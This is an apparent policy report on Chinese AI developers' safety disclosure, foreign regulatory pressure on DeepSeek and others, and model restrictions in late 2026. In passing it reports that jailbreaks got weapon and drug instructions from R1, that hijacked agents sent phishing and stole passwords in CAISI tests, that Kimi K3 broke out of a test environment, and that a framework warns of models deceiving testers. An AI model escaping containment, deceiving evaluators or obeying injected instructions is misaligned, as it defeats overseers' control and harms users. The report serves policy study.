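The most detailed check on Chinese disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main results:

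- 31 models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that matched that specific model.
- Nine of those 31 had a result available at or before launch, which is 1.1% of all the models.
- For 813 models, the researchers found no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 models unaccounted for. They presumably came with some statement about safety that was too vague to count as a result.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains how SemiAnalysis counted published safety results. The researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched the accompanying model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result only if it included a number or a substantial finding on a specific topic, such as harmful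 output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or how easily users could bypass the safeguards. They did not count a statement that the company had trained the model to be safe.

The researchers also did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions. This is strict but sensible, because a smaller version may behave differently. The rule also lowers the percentage for any company that releases many versions. Suppose one developer releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests of the largest, while another releases only the largest and publishes the same tests. The first developer scores 10% and the second scores 100%, although both have told the public the same thing about their best model.

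For this reason SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank the companies by safety. It also stressed that a company that has published no test results may still have done some testing. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyber attack skills without publishing the results.

The 3.6% figure can be hard to interpret because SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but that isn't comparable to 3.6% of everything nine companies released in almost six years. Part of that period came before most developers anywhere published safety tests.

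A fair comparison would apply the same definition of a safety result to each company's flagship models from the past year. It would also include Western companies that release open weights, such as the French developer Mistral, because they are more likely to publish a model in many sizes.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have published model cards describing several kinds of dangerous-capability test, including studies of how much a model helps people cause harm. An earlier survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations.

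The leading American and Chinese laboratories do differ in how much they disclose, but we cannot use the 3.6% to measure the difference.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public material and information the companies gave them.

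Anthropic ranked first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. DeepSeek received an F, but so did Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, which ranked last. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* ranks Alibaba sixth and gives two different ranks for DeepSeek. Eighth fits best with DeepSeek's F, and would put Zhipu fifth, directly behind Meta.

These grades partly measure how much a company is willing to say. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about them. A company that tests carefully in private but ignores the survey could get a worse grade than one that tests less and explains itself well. Mistral, which had a reason to object because it came last, complained that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. The complaint has some merit, since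 open weights rule out some of the safeguards available to a closed developer.

The grades only partly follow nationality. If Zhipu and Alibaba did finish fifth and sixth, they beat one American company and one French one. But the top four companies are all American, and they are also the main targets of Western campaigners. No company received an A in any category, and the institute considered all nine inadequate on existential safety, which covers keeping future human-level AI under control.

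### What Chinese developers mean by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing a model from causing harm, while security means protection from enemies and attackers. In Chinese politics, *anquan* also includes protecting the Communist Party's rule.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Chinese and English. The title page translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. When a Chinese company promises *anquan* tests, an English reader cannot tell from the word alone whether the company will check for help with bioweapons, leaked data or criticism of the Party.

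Singer takes the optimistic view. He describes a "surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Alliance's. He also thinks China often produces its own version of an international idea before joining the international effort. For example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an intergovernmental statement on AI risk agreed in Britain in November 2023.

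The China Media Project thinks this reading is naive. It points out that the government had been preparing its own safety standards since at least February 2024, so the companies that signed the Alliance's text in December knew what officials meant by "safety". Sample test questions accompanying the standards treat support for human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the researchers asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratisation, it replied that no such process existed. They also argue that safety work should prevent the use of AI to control what people read, a danger that more Chinese "safety" could make worse.

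The China Media Project had named Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, among those who see convergence. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, he said that the "overwhelming majority" of the time companies spend on the tests that regulators require goes on political and social content. So the optimists and the sceptics agree on more than it seems. Chinese officials have started to write about catastrophic risk, but companies still spend most of their compliance effort on censorship.

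Official documents have acknowledged more of AI's risks since Singer wrote. The TC260 framework of September 2026 warns that AI could speed up its own improvement beyond what people can predict or control. According to Arab 48, the framework also discusses models that deceive their testers or hide what they can do. But it calls innovation the first priority, and SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no binding duties based on how capable a model is.

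The China Media Project makes the stronger case about what the Alliance's signatories were mainly testing for when they signed. Singer may still prove right about the direction, especially since the Alliance's earlier recommendations became rules. Either way, asking which tests a company ran is more useful than asking what it meant by *anquan*.

### How to judge a promise

Four checks are usually enough:

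1. Find out who signed, which text they signed and when. Use the official list, since news reports may predate later additions.
2. Pick out what an outsider can check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but only its staff know whether it tested a model in private.
3. Look at what had appeared by the deadline, and note separately what came later. A framework that is a year late is still useful, but the company broke its promise.
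4. Compare the promise with independent tests of the released model, and check what those tests measured.

DeepSeek signed the Alliance's text in December 2024 but not the Seoul commitments, so it was not obliged to provide a framework by February 2025. It did promise to assess models before releasing them. Outsiders could check this only if DeepSeek published the results, and the Alliance's text set no deadline for publishing them.

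In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the China Media Project reported that its staff got instructions for making drugs and weapons from DeepSeek's R1 in about five minutes. They did this by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max failed in the same way, while OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. The test was informal, and jailbreaks also work on Western models, though some take experts hours to break.

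DeepSeek did test its model, and its own technical papers reported that the model was up to three times easier to jailbreak than comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company said that a separate risk control system solved the problem, but the testers got their answers on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running. The Alliance's text required developers to test their models and promptly fix problems but set no pass mark, so DeepSeek could keep much of its promise while offering a model that a beginner could misuse.

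### Two errors

People who want to show that China takes safety seriously often treat a company's signature on a safety commitment as evidence that it has kept the commitment. Twenty-two Chinese companies had signed some version of the Alliance's commitments by July 2025, but their test results are hard to find. Counting signatures can also make a company look worse than it is. Someone who checked only the Seoul list in December 2026 would have missed DeepSeek's new policy.

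Critics of China tend to make the opposite error and hold Chinese companies to a standard that Western signatories also miss. Zhipu's failure to publish a framework doesn't prove that Chinese promises are worthless. Five signatories from outside China apparently failed in the same way, and few people draw that conclusion about French or American promises. Critics should judge both groups by the same deadline and compare their rates of publication, which still favour the companies outside China.

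The right comparison also depends on what campaigners are asking for. The critic has a point about the gap if they want OpenAI to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, which leading American laboratories already do to some extent and leading Chinese ones mostly do not. If campaigners want Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, the gap is much smaller than it was in 2024, because most Chinese developers never made such a promise and the leading American laboratories had weakened or dropped theirs by mid-2026.

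## Measuring what foreign bans, tests and laws changed

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise loses little unless someone can punish it. Foreign governments can do that by closing their markets, and several acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Italy and South Korea make the best comparison because both objected to how DeepSeek's app handled personal data, but the app returned to app stores with changes only in South Korea.

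### Italy's ban

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to ask DeepSeek which personal data it collected, where the data came from, what it used them for and whether it stored them in China. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that serves people in the EU has to answer such questions even if it has no office there.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. In its formal order of that day, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante found that DeepSeek was plainly serving people in Italy and banned it from processing their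 data.

The Garante cited several breaches. DeepSeek had not properly answered its questions, had published its privacy policy only in English and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It also stored users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. A company can translate a policy and appoint a representative within weeks, but it would struggle to convince a European regulator that data stored in China is adequately protected. The Garante did not say which changes would end the ban.

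DeepSeek made some changes anyway. The legal scholars Christakis and Raj (2026) found in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that DeepSeek had added a section for European users to its privacy policy by 14 February. By December that section gave a legal basis for each use of data, listed users' rights and stated that the data went to China. DeepSeek also appointed an EU representative in late May, about four months after Italy's ban, which was still in force in January 2026.

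The ban may not be the main reason for these changes. By mid-February regulators in a dozen other EU countries were looking into DeepSeek, had received complaints about it or had warned people to be careful with it, and the company could still keep those markets.

It also had OpenAI's example to follow, which showed that an Italian ban can end quickly if the company cooperates. The Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let people keep their data out of training.

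### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also began by sending DeepSeek questions, which it had to email because the company had no representative in the country. In its privacy policy, which was available only in Chinese and English, DeepSeek disclosed that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". The PIPC soon found that the app was sending data, including what users typed to the chatbot, to a cloud service owned by ByteDance.

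The PIPC did not ban the app. It recommended that DeepSeek stop new downloads while it fixed the problems, and DeepSeek agreed. The suspension began at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it. The changes then came over about ten weeks:

1. On 17 March DeepSeek let users opt out of having their data used for training, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.
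2. On 28 March it gave the PIPC a privacy policy in Korean. It explained that it had written the keystroke clause before deciding what to collect, and said it had never collected such data.
3. On 10 April it stopped sending users' prompts to ByteDance's cloud. DeepSeek had justified this as a way to improve security and the app's design, but the PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the full text.
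4. On 24 April the PIPC published its findings. It told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and check for children's data.
5. On 28 April DeepSeek published a revised policy, and downloads resumed the same day.

DeepSeek made most of the changes while it was waiting to return to the app stores, before the PIPC published its findings. PIPC chairman Ko Hak-su said in March that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025).

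It is less certain that DeepSeek did everything the PIPC asked. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. On the day downloads resumed, an official said the PIPC had not yet verified that the prompts sent to ByteDance's cloud were gone. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

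South Korea got DeepSeek to make real changes to its product, including one that stopped private conversations from being sent to another company. But none of its demands concerned dangerous capabilities. The case shows that a foreign regulator can make DeepSeek change how it handles data. It is much weaker evidence about whether a regulator could make the company delay a model or test whether the model helps with cyber attacks, which would be a greater burden on the company.

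### Demands that DeepSeek ignored or could not meet

On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or prove that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone send such a notice. The two companies decided for themselves how to respond and left the app in their stores.

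DeepSeek had appointed its EU representative between those two dates, so it was willing to meet at least one European demand at the time. Appointing a representative is easy, but it would have been far harder to persuade Berlin that the data were safe in China, where the commissioner said the authorities had extensive rights of access. Christakis and Raj doubt her legal argument because the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad may not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, although its other rules still do. DeepSeek therefore had a plausible legal defence against a demand that was hard to meet, and its app was still available.

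Many governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and South Korea, also banned DeepSeek from official devices, as did several American agencies. These bans protect government data but don't require DeepSeek to do anything, so they don't count as failed attempts to change its conduct.

### What happened after public tests

Test results could put pressure on a developer even without the threat of a government ban, because customers may avoid a model that an official laboratory has found unsafe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, published its first tests of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large differences in security.

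One was in agent hijacking. An AI agent carries out tasks by reading material and using software, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page and hope the agent follows them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

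When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

NIST's announcement contains no request to DeepSeek and no response from it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed buyers, using the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek had little to gain by responding, because the government was telling people not to use its products regardless of what the company did. Chinese readers could also have seen the report as an attack by a rival, as Chinese participants saw American criticism in Gruffydd-Jones's survey experiments.

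A company may act even if it doesn't respond publicly. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment when the PIPC announced its findings in April 2025 (Lee and Yim, 2025, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*). Four days later, it published the changes the PIPC wanted. We would learn more by testing its next model in the same way.

CAISI did not publish such a test. CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship in November 2025, and CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost in April 2026. Neither evaluation reported hijacking or jailbreaking results, so we can't tell from them whether DeepSeek had fixed the flaws CAISI found in September 2025.

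To find out whether CAISI's criticism led DeepSeek to make its models more resistant to attacks, testers would need to repeat the same attacks on R1-0528 and V4 Pro. They should also test an old and a new model from a Chinese developer that CAISI had not criticised. If both developers improved by the same amount, the criticism probably had little effect.

In 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for cyber attack skills. On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. On a harder set of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, K3 failed to run its own code on any task, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that testers had switched off the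 American models' safeguards. The testers found separately that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The evaluation evidently did not persuade Moonshot to withhold K3's weights, which it released afterward. Moonshot then cut offensive cyber functions from the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Beijing had drafted export controls by then, so we cannot tell from the order of events alone whether the foreign test influenced the cuts.

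### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act could give European regulators more influence over Chinese developers, because it covers safety as well as privacy and can affect access to the whole EU. It applies to general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

Providers of these models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An efficient developer might use fewer, but the European Commission can still classify a model as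 a systemic risk because of what it can do.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

These four risks closely match those in the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

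The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order changes and restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These limits would affect Chinese developers very differently. If MiniMax's revenue in the second half of 2026 matched the first half, 3% of the year's total would be about US$7 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply. At its September-quarter rate, Alibaba's revenue would be well over a trillion yuan a year, and its maximum fine would be roughly €4 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. But MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, so it may worry more about losing European customers than about the fine.

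### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent formal requests for information that week. Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' articles, gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right for the first requests because Euractiv had already reported them.

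Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that in its safety requests the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release.

A separate set of requests concerned copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received these, while Virkkunen later put the number at about 20. She said about ten companies had received the safety requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

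She did not name the Chinese companies or say which questions they had received. They may all have been asked only about copyright, so it is too early to say that Brussels is checking how DeepSeek protects its weights. None appears to have replied in public, but that is weak evidence of defiance because they can answer the Commission privately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral also did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received requests.

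If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company. Chinese developers would therefore get a warning and a chance to comply before any fine.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's AI research helped modernise China's armed forces. American companies now need a licence to sell Zhipu advanced chips and other controlled technology, and the department will normally refuse one. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

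A company can apply to leave the list, but the government committee that decides must agree unanimously. The US government did not name any safety measure that would get Zhipu removed. Even if Zhipu tested every model for biological risks and delayed each release by a month, it would have no particular reason to expect access to American chips.

Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments only eight months before the listing. The United States was concerned about the Chinese military, not safety frameworks, so the listing did not contradict anything agreed at Seoul. Even so, a Chinese executive might conclude that signing international safety promises brings a company no benefit from the United States.

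The US listing may still serve its own purpose if it makes computing power harder for Zhipu to get. It has not stopped the company from going public in Hong Kong, growing quickly or staging the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. But it gave Zhipu no reason to adopt measures like a staged release, because Washington had offered nothing in return.

### A working rule for foreign pressure

Foreign pressure on a Chinese developer seems to work better when the market matters to the company, the demand is specific, and the company can keep or regain access by complying. The table compares the cases on these points.

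| Pressure | Did the market matter? | Was there a demand the company could meet? | Did compliance bring access? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's suspension | Yes, according to the PIPC | Yes | Yes | New policy, opt-out and an end to prompt transfers to ByteDance's cloud |
| Italy's ban | DeepSeek said no | Only in part | Not by January 2026 | New European policy and representative |
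| Berlin's request | Unclear | Very difficult | The app never left the stores | Apple and Google kept the app |
| CAISI's 2025 tests | Unclear | No demand | No | Not known, because CAISI did not publish a repeat test |
| Zhipu's Entity List entry | Zhipu lost access to US technology | No safety demand | No clear route | No safety measure known to result |
| EU AI Act requests | Depends on the company | Yes | Yes, it can avoid fines and restrictions | Too early to tell |

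These cases fit the rule but are weak evidence for it. The first four involved DeepSeek, and we know how much it valued Italy and South Korea as markets mainly from what it told their regulators. It had an obvious motive to tell Italy it had no interest in the market, because it was also arguing that European law did not apply to it. Its statement to South Korea may have been partly courtesy towards a regulator it needed to satisfy.

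Another explanation is the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, which Christakis and Raj say made its threats more credible. They also suggest that DeepSeek, as a small start-up facing questions from many countries at once, may have dealt with the most urgent first. The Garante also imposed its ban two days after its first letter, while the PIPC gave DeepSeek weeks to respond and kept talking to it.

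The EU's requests will allow a better test if MiniMax and Tencent received similar ones, but the Commission has not disclosed whether they did. If the rule is right, MiniMax should cooperate more fully than Tencent, which depends much less on foreign customers. If Tencent cooperates just as fully, foreign sales may matter less than the rule implies.

### Where open weights defeat the rule

When a government blocks an app, people can still use the model if the developer has published its weights. Someone in Rome can download R1 from a model-sharing site and run it on a rented computer without contacting DeepSeek. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud computers in much the same way. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from such sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, after Italy's ban and most of the other official action.

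Whether this matters depends on why the app was blocked. Italy and South Korea were worried about users' data, and open weights can help with that because a person who runs the model on their own machine sends no prompts to China. Ko Hak-su said that companies should be encouraged to use open-source models while his commission was keeping DeepSeek's app out of app stores.

If the worry is instead that the model can help someone attack a hospital's network, a ban would not stop the attacker, who does not need the official app and can download the weights in a country that has no restrictions. DeepSeek might still lose some paying customers.

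DeepSeek's market share is low in the West, but Microsoft researchers put it at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 11% to 18% in parts of Africa. Christakis and Raj credit regulators with holding DeepSeek back in the West. That may be partly right, but Western users also have easy access to strong American models, so DeepSeek might have had a small share there even without bans.

For dangerous capabilities, a foreign regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights. The EU could require a risk assessment as a condition of offering the next model in Europe. This would work best on a developer that wants to sell a closed model to European businesses. A developer that gives its weights away and earns most of its money in China could skip the European launch, and people in Europe would probably download the model anyway.

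## Working out why Chinese developers restricted their models in late 2026

In autumn 2026 several Chinese developers restricted their models, although no foreign government is known to have ordered it. Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model, Tencent and Moonshot removed offensive cyber functions, and DeepSeek wrote rules for deciding when to publish weights. These steps came within three months of a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for leading laboratories to slow down. Western pressure may have contributed, but the timing alone does not establish that.

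### How China received the call to slow down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. In it he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and backed export controls on advanced chips, so Chinese readers read the case for safety alongside a case for holding China back. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was asked about the essay and warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

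The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, then accused the American executives of protecting their market position. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared a day after the press disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise US$100 billion on the stock market. Anthropic was also still buying computing power, including more than US$100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, added that compulsory tests and audits would slow newcomers more than established companies, which can afford them.

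Liu Dian's argument is the best of these because it does not depend on Amodei's motives. A company can profit from a warning that is also true. The complaint that the Americans were not slowing down is also out of date. Liu reports that OpenAI said on 18 November it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic later postponed its next training run.

Chinese developers also showed little enthusiasm for slowing down. They released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to an October report by Nikkei Asia that NDTV Profit summarised. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

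This is weak evidence about company policy, because one engineer does not speak for DeepSeek and developers had probably trained most of the 16 models before Amodei wrote his request. But nobody in these accounts was preparing to do what he asked.

### What happened between August and December

1. In August, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights.
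2. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six risks of AI. He called for a platform to supervise AI safety, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026).
3. Between 12 and 18 October, the Ministry of Commerce presented draft export controls on certain advanced models. The date comes from Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026).
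4. On 19 October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' software that uses its technology.
5. In early November, China's state planning commission said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.
6. During November, Tencent released Hy4 with weaker cyber functions. By the end of the month Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen without the weights.
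7. On 26 November, Concordia AI published an assessment of a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek had commissioned.
8. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy.

Chen Yixin's article was almost certainly not a reply to Amodei's, although it came out a day later. It also ran in the eighth issue of the internet regulator's magazine, so the editors probably had the text before Amodei's appeared. Chen warned first of a political risk, that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, and second of cyber attacks. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making attacks cheaper and endangering China's critical infrastructure, according to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026).

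The October draft proposed a rule in response to that worry. Ding and Anderson report that the ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Under the draft, it could also restrict the deployment abroad of language models it considers "world-leading".

Such a rule would be hard to follow for a company that publishes weights, since it cannot choose who downloads them. If publishing weights counts as exporting them, the developer has to remove the forbidden ability first or withhold the weights. Tencent and Moonshot removed the ability, while Alibaba withheld the weights.

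### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek put the summary in the "transparency centre" of its website. It covers four risks that DeepSeek calls systemic (系统性风险): cyber attacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, the company wrote that the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause such risks.

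The company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers by comparing it with models that already exist.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce the risks, get the ethics committee's approval and consider a staged release |
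| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | As for L2, and also document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A new model that is as good at hacking as the best closed American model but mediocre at persuasion would be L3 for cyber attacks and L1 for manipulation, and its low manipulation tier would not offset its high cyber tier.

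Any model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish must also be tested without online filters. People who download the weights don't get the filters that block dangerous requests on DeepSeek's website, so testing with them on would make the model look safer than it will be for those users. DeepSeek had relied on such filters to make up for R1's weak resistance to jailbreaking, so the requirement as written is a real improvement.

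The tests measure what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards work, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

A DeepSeek ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this. It has a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, and its members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them.

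The main weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. Some committee members work on the products whose release they must approve, and DeepSeek keeps its record of the safety margin internal. An outsider who sees L3 weights appear online cannot tell how large the margin was or whether anyone measured it carefully. Liu also doubts that companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

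### Six explanations

We would expect to see different evidence depending on which of the six explanations below was the main one. The table lists that evidence for each explanation.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording or content | Who moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulation | After official signals, perhaps before the final rules | Cyber attacks and critical infrastructure | Large developers with strong models, wherever they sell |
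| EU law | After enforcement began in August 2026 | Systemic risk and the Code of Practice's categories | Developers that sell in Europe, especially MiniMax |
| Misuse incidents | Soon after an attack or failed test | The kind of misuse that occurred | Developers of the misused models, such as DeepSeek |
| Commercial gain | When a model is good enough to charge for | Closed weights, with few other limits | Companies that sell cloud services, especially Alibaba |
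| Imitation of Western laboratories | After similar Western measures | Terms and methods from Western companies | Developers with close knowledge of Western practice |
| Campaigning | After a demand reached the company | What the campaigners asked for | Developers that campaigners had targeted |

No single explanation fits all five developers, and there is no reason why one should.

### Tencent and Moonshot

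Chinese regulation is the explanation that best fits these two companies. Both cut offensive cyber functions, the ability the October draft singled out, and neither is reported to have limited help with biological weapons or manipulation. Tencent makes most of its money in China, so European law and foreign campaigners had little influence over it.

Moonshot had its own reasons to restrict its models. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the model broke out of the test environment, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Forbes had also reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek and Kimi models, along with an older version of Claude, against up to 100 organisations. But Tencent made the same kind of cut at about the same time without a comparable incident, which suggests a common cause. This is an inference, because neither company has publicly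 said that the draft prompted its decision.

Tencent released Hy4 only a few weeks after the ministry presented its proposal, so the proposal may not explain all of the model's restrictions. A few weeks is long enough to train a finished model to refuse certain requests, but if Tencent removed hacking material from the original training data, it must have started before the proposal. It may have known about the proposal in advance, since large Chinese companies help write technical standards, or it may have acted on earlier warnings such as Chen Yixin's article.

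Sincere concern may also have played a part. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Yao used to work at OpenAI, so Western practice could have influenced him too. We can't separate these motives from the outside, and a company may have acted early both because it expected a rule and because it agreed with it.

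### Alibaba

Alibaba's decision is harder to explain because regulation and commercial gain would both lead it to withhold the weights. The company rents out computing power, and customers who can't download the best Qwen model have to use it through Alibaba.

Alibaba's history favours the commercial explanation. It withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, more than a year before the export draft. It has also continued to open smaller models, and TechNode reported on 4 December that it had released Qwen4-35B-A3B. Giving away a smaller model and charging for the best one is an ordinary way to attract customers.

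But Ding and Anderson also report that recent Alibaba models had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Commercial gain doesn't explain the weaker offensive abilities, because they make the product less useful to a security company that wants to test its own network. Most likely, Alibaba closed its flagship partly or mainly for money and reduced its models' offensive cyber abilities because of Beijing.

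Alibaba's later conduct could show why it kept the weights closed. If it publishes them once other models have overtaken this one, or once the ministry has confirmed that it may, the export draft probably mattered more than commercial gain. If it keeps them closed after both, commercial gain is the better explanation.

### Zhipu

Zhipu's security review came in August, before both Amodei's essay and the export draft. Neither can have caused it.

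Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 also favoured defenders, so it is plausible that Zhipu was imitating Anthropic. But Zhipu still published the weights, so its release gave defenders a head start without a lasting restriction on the model.

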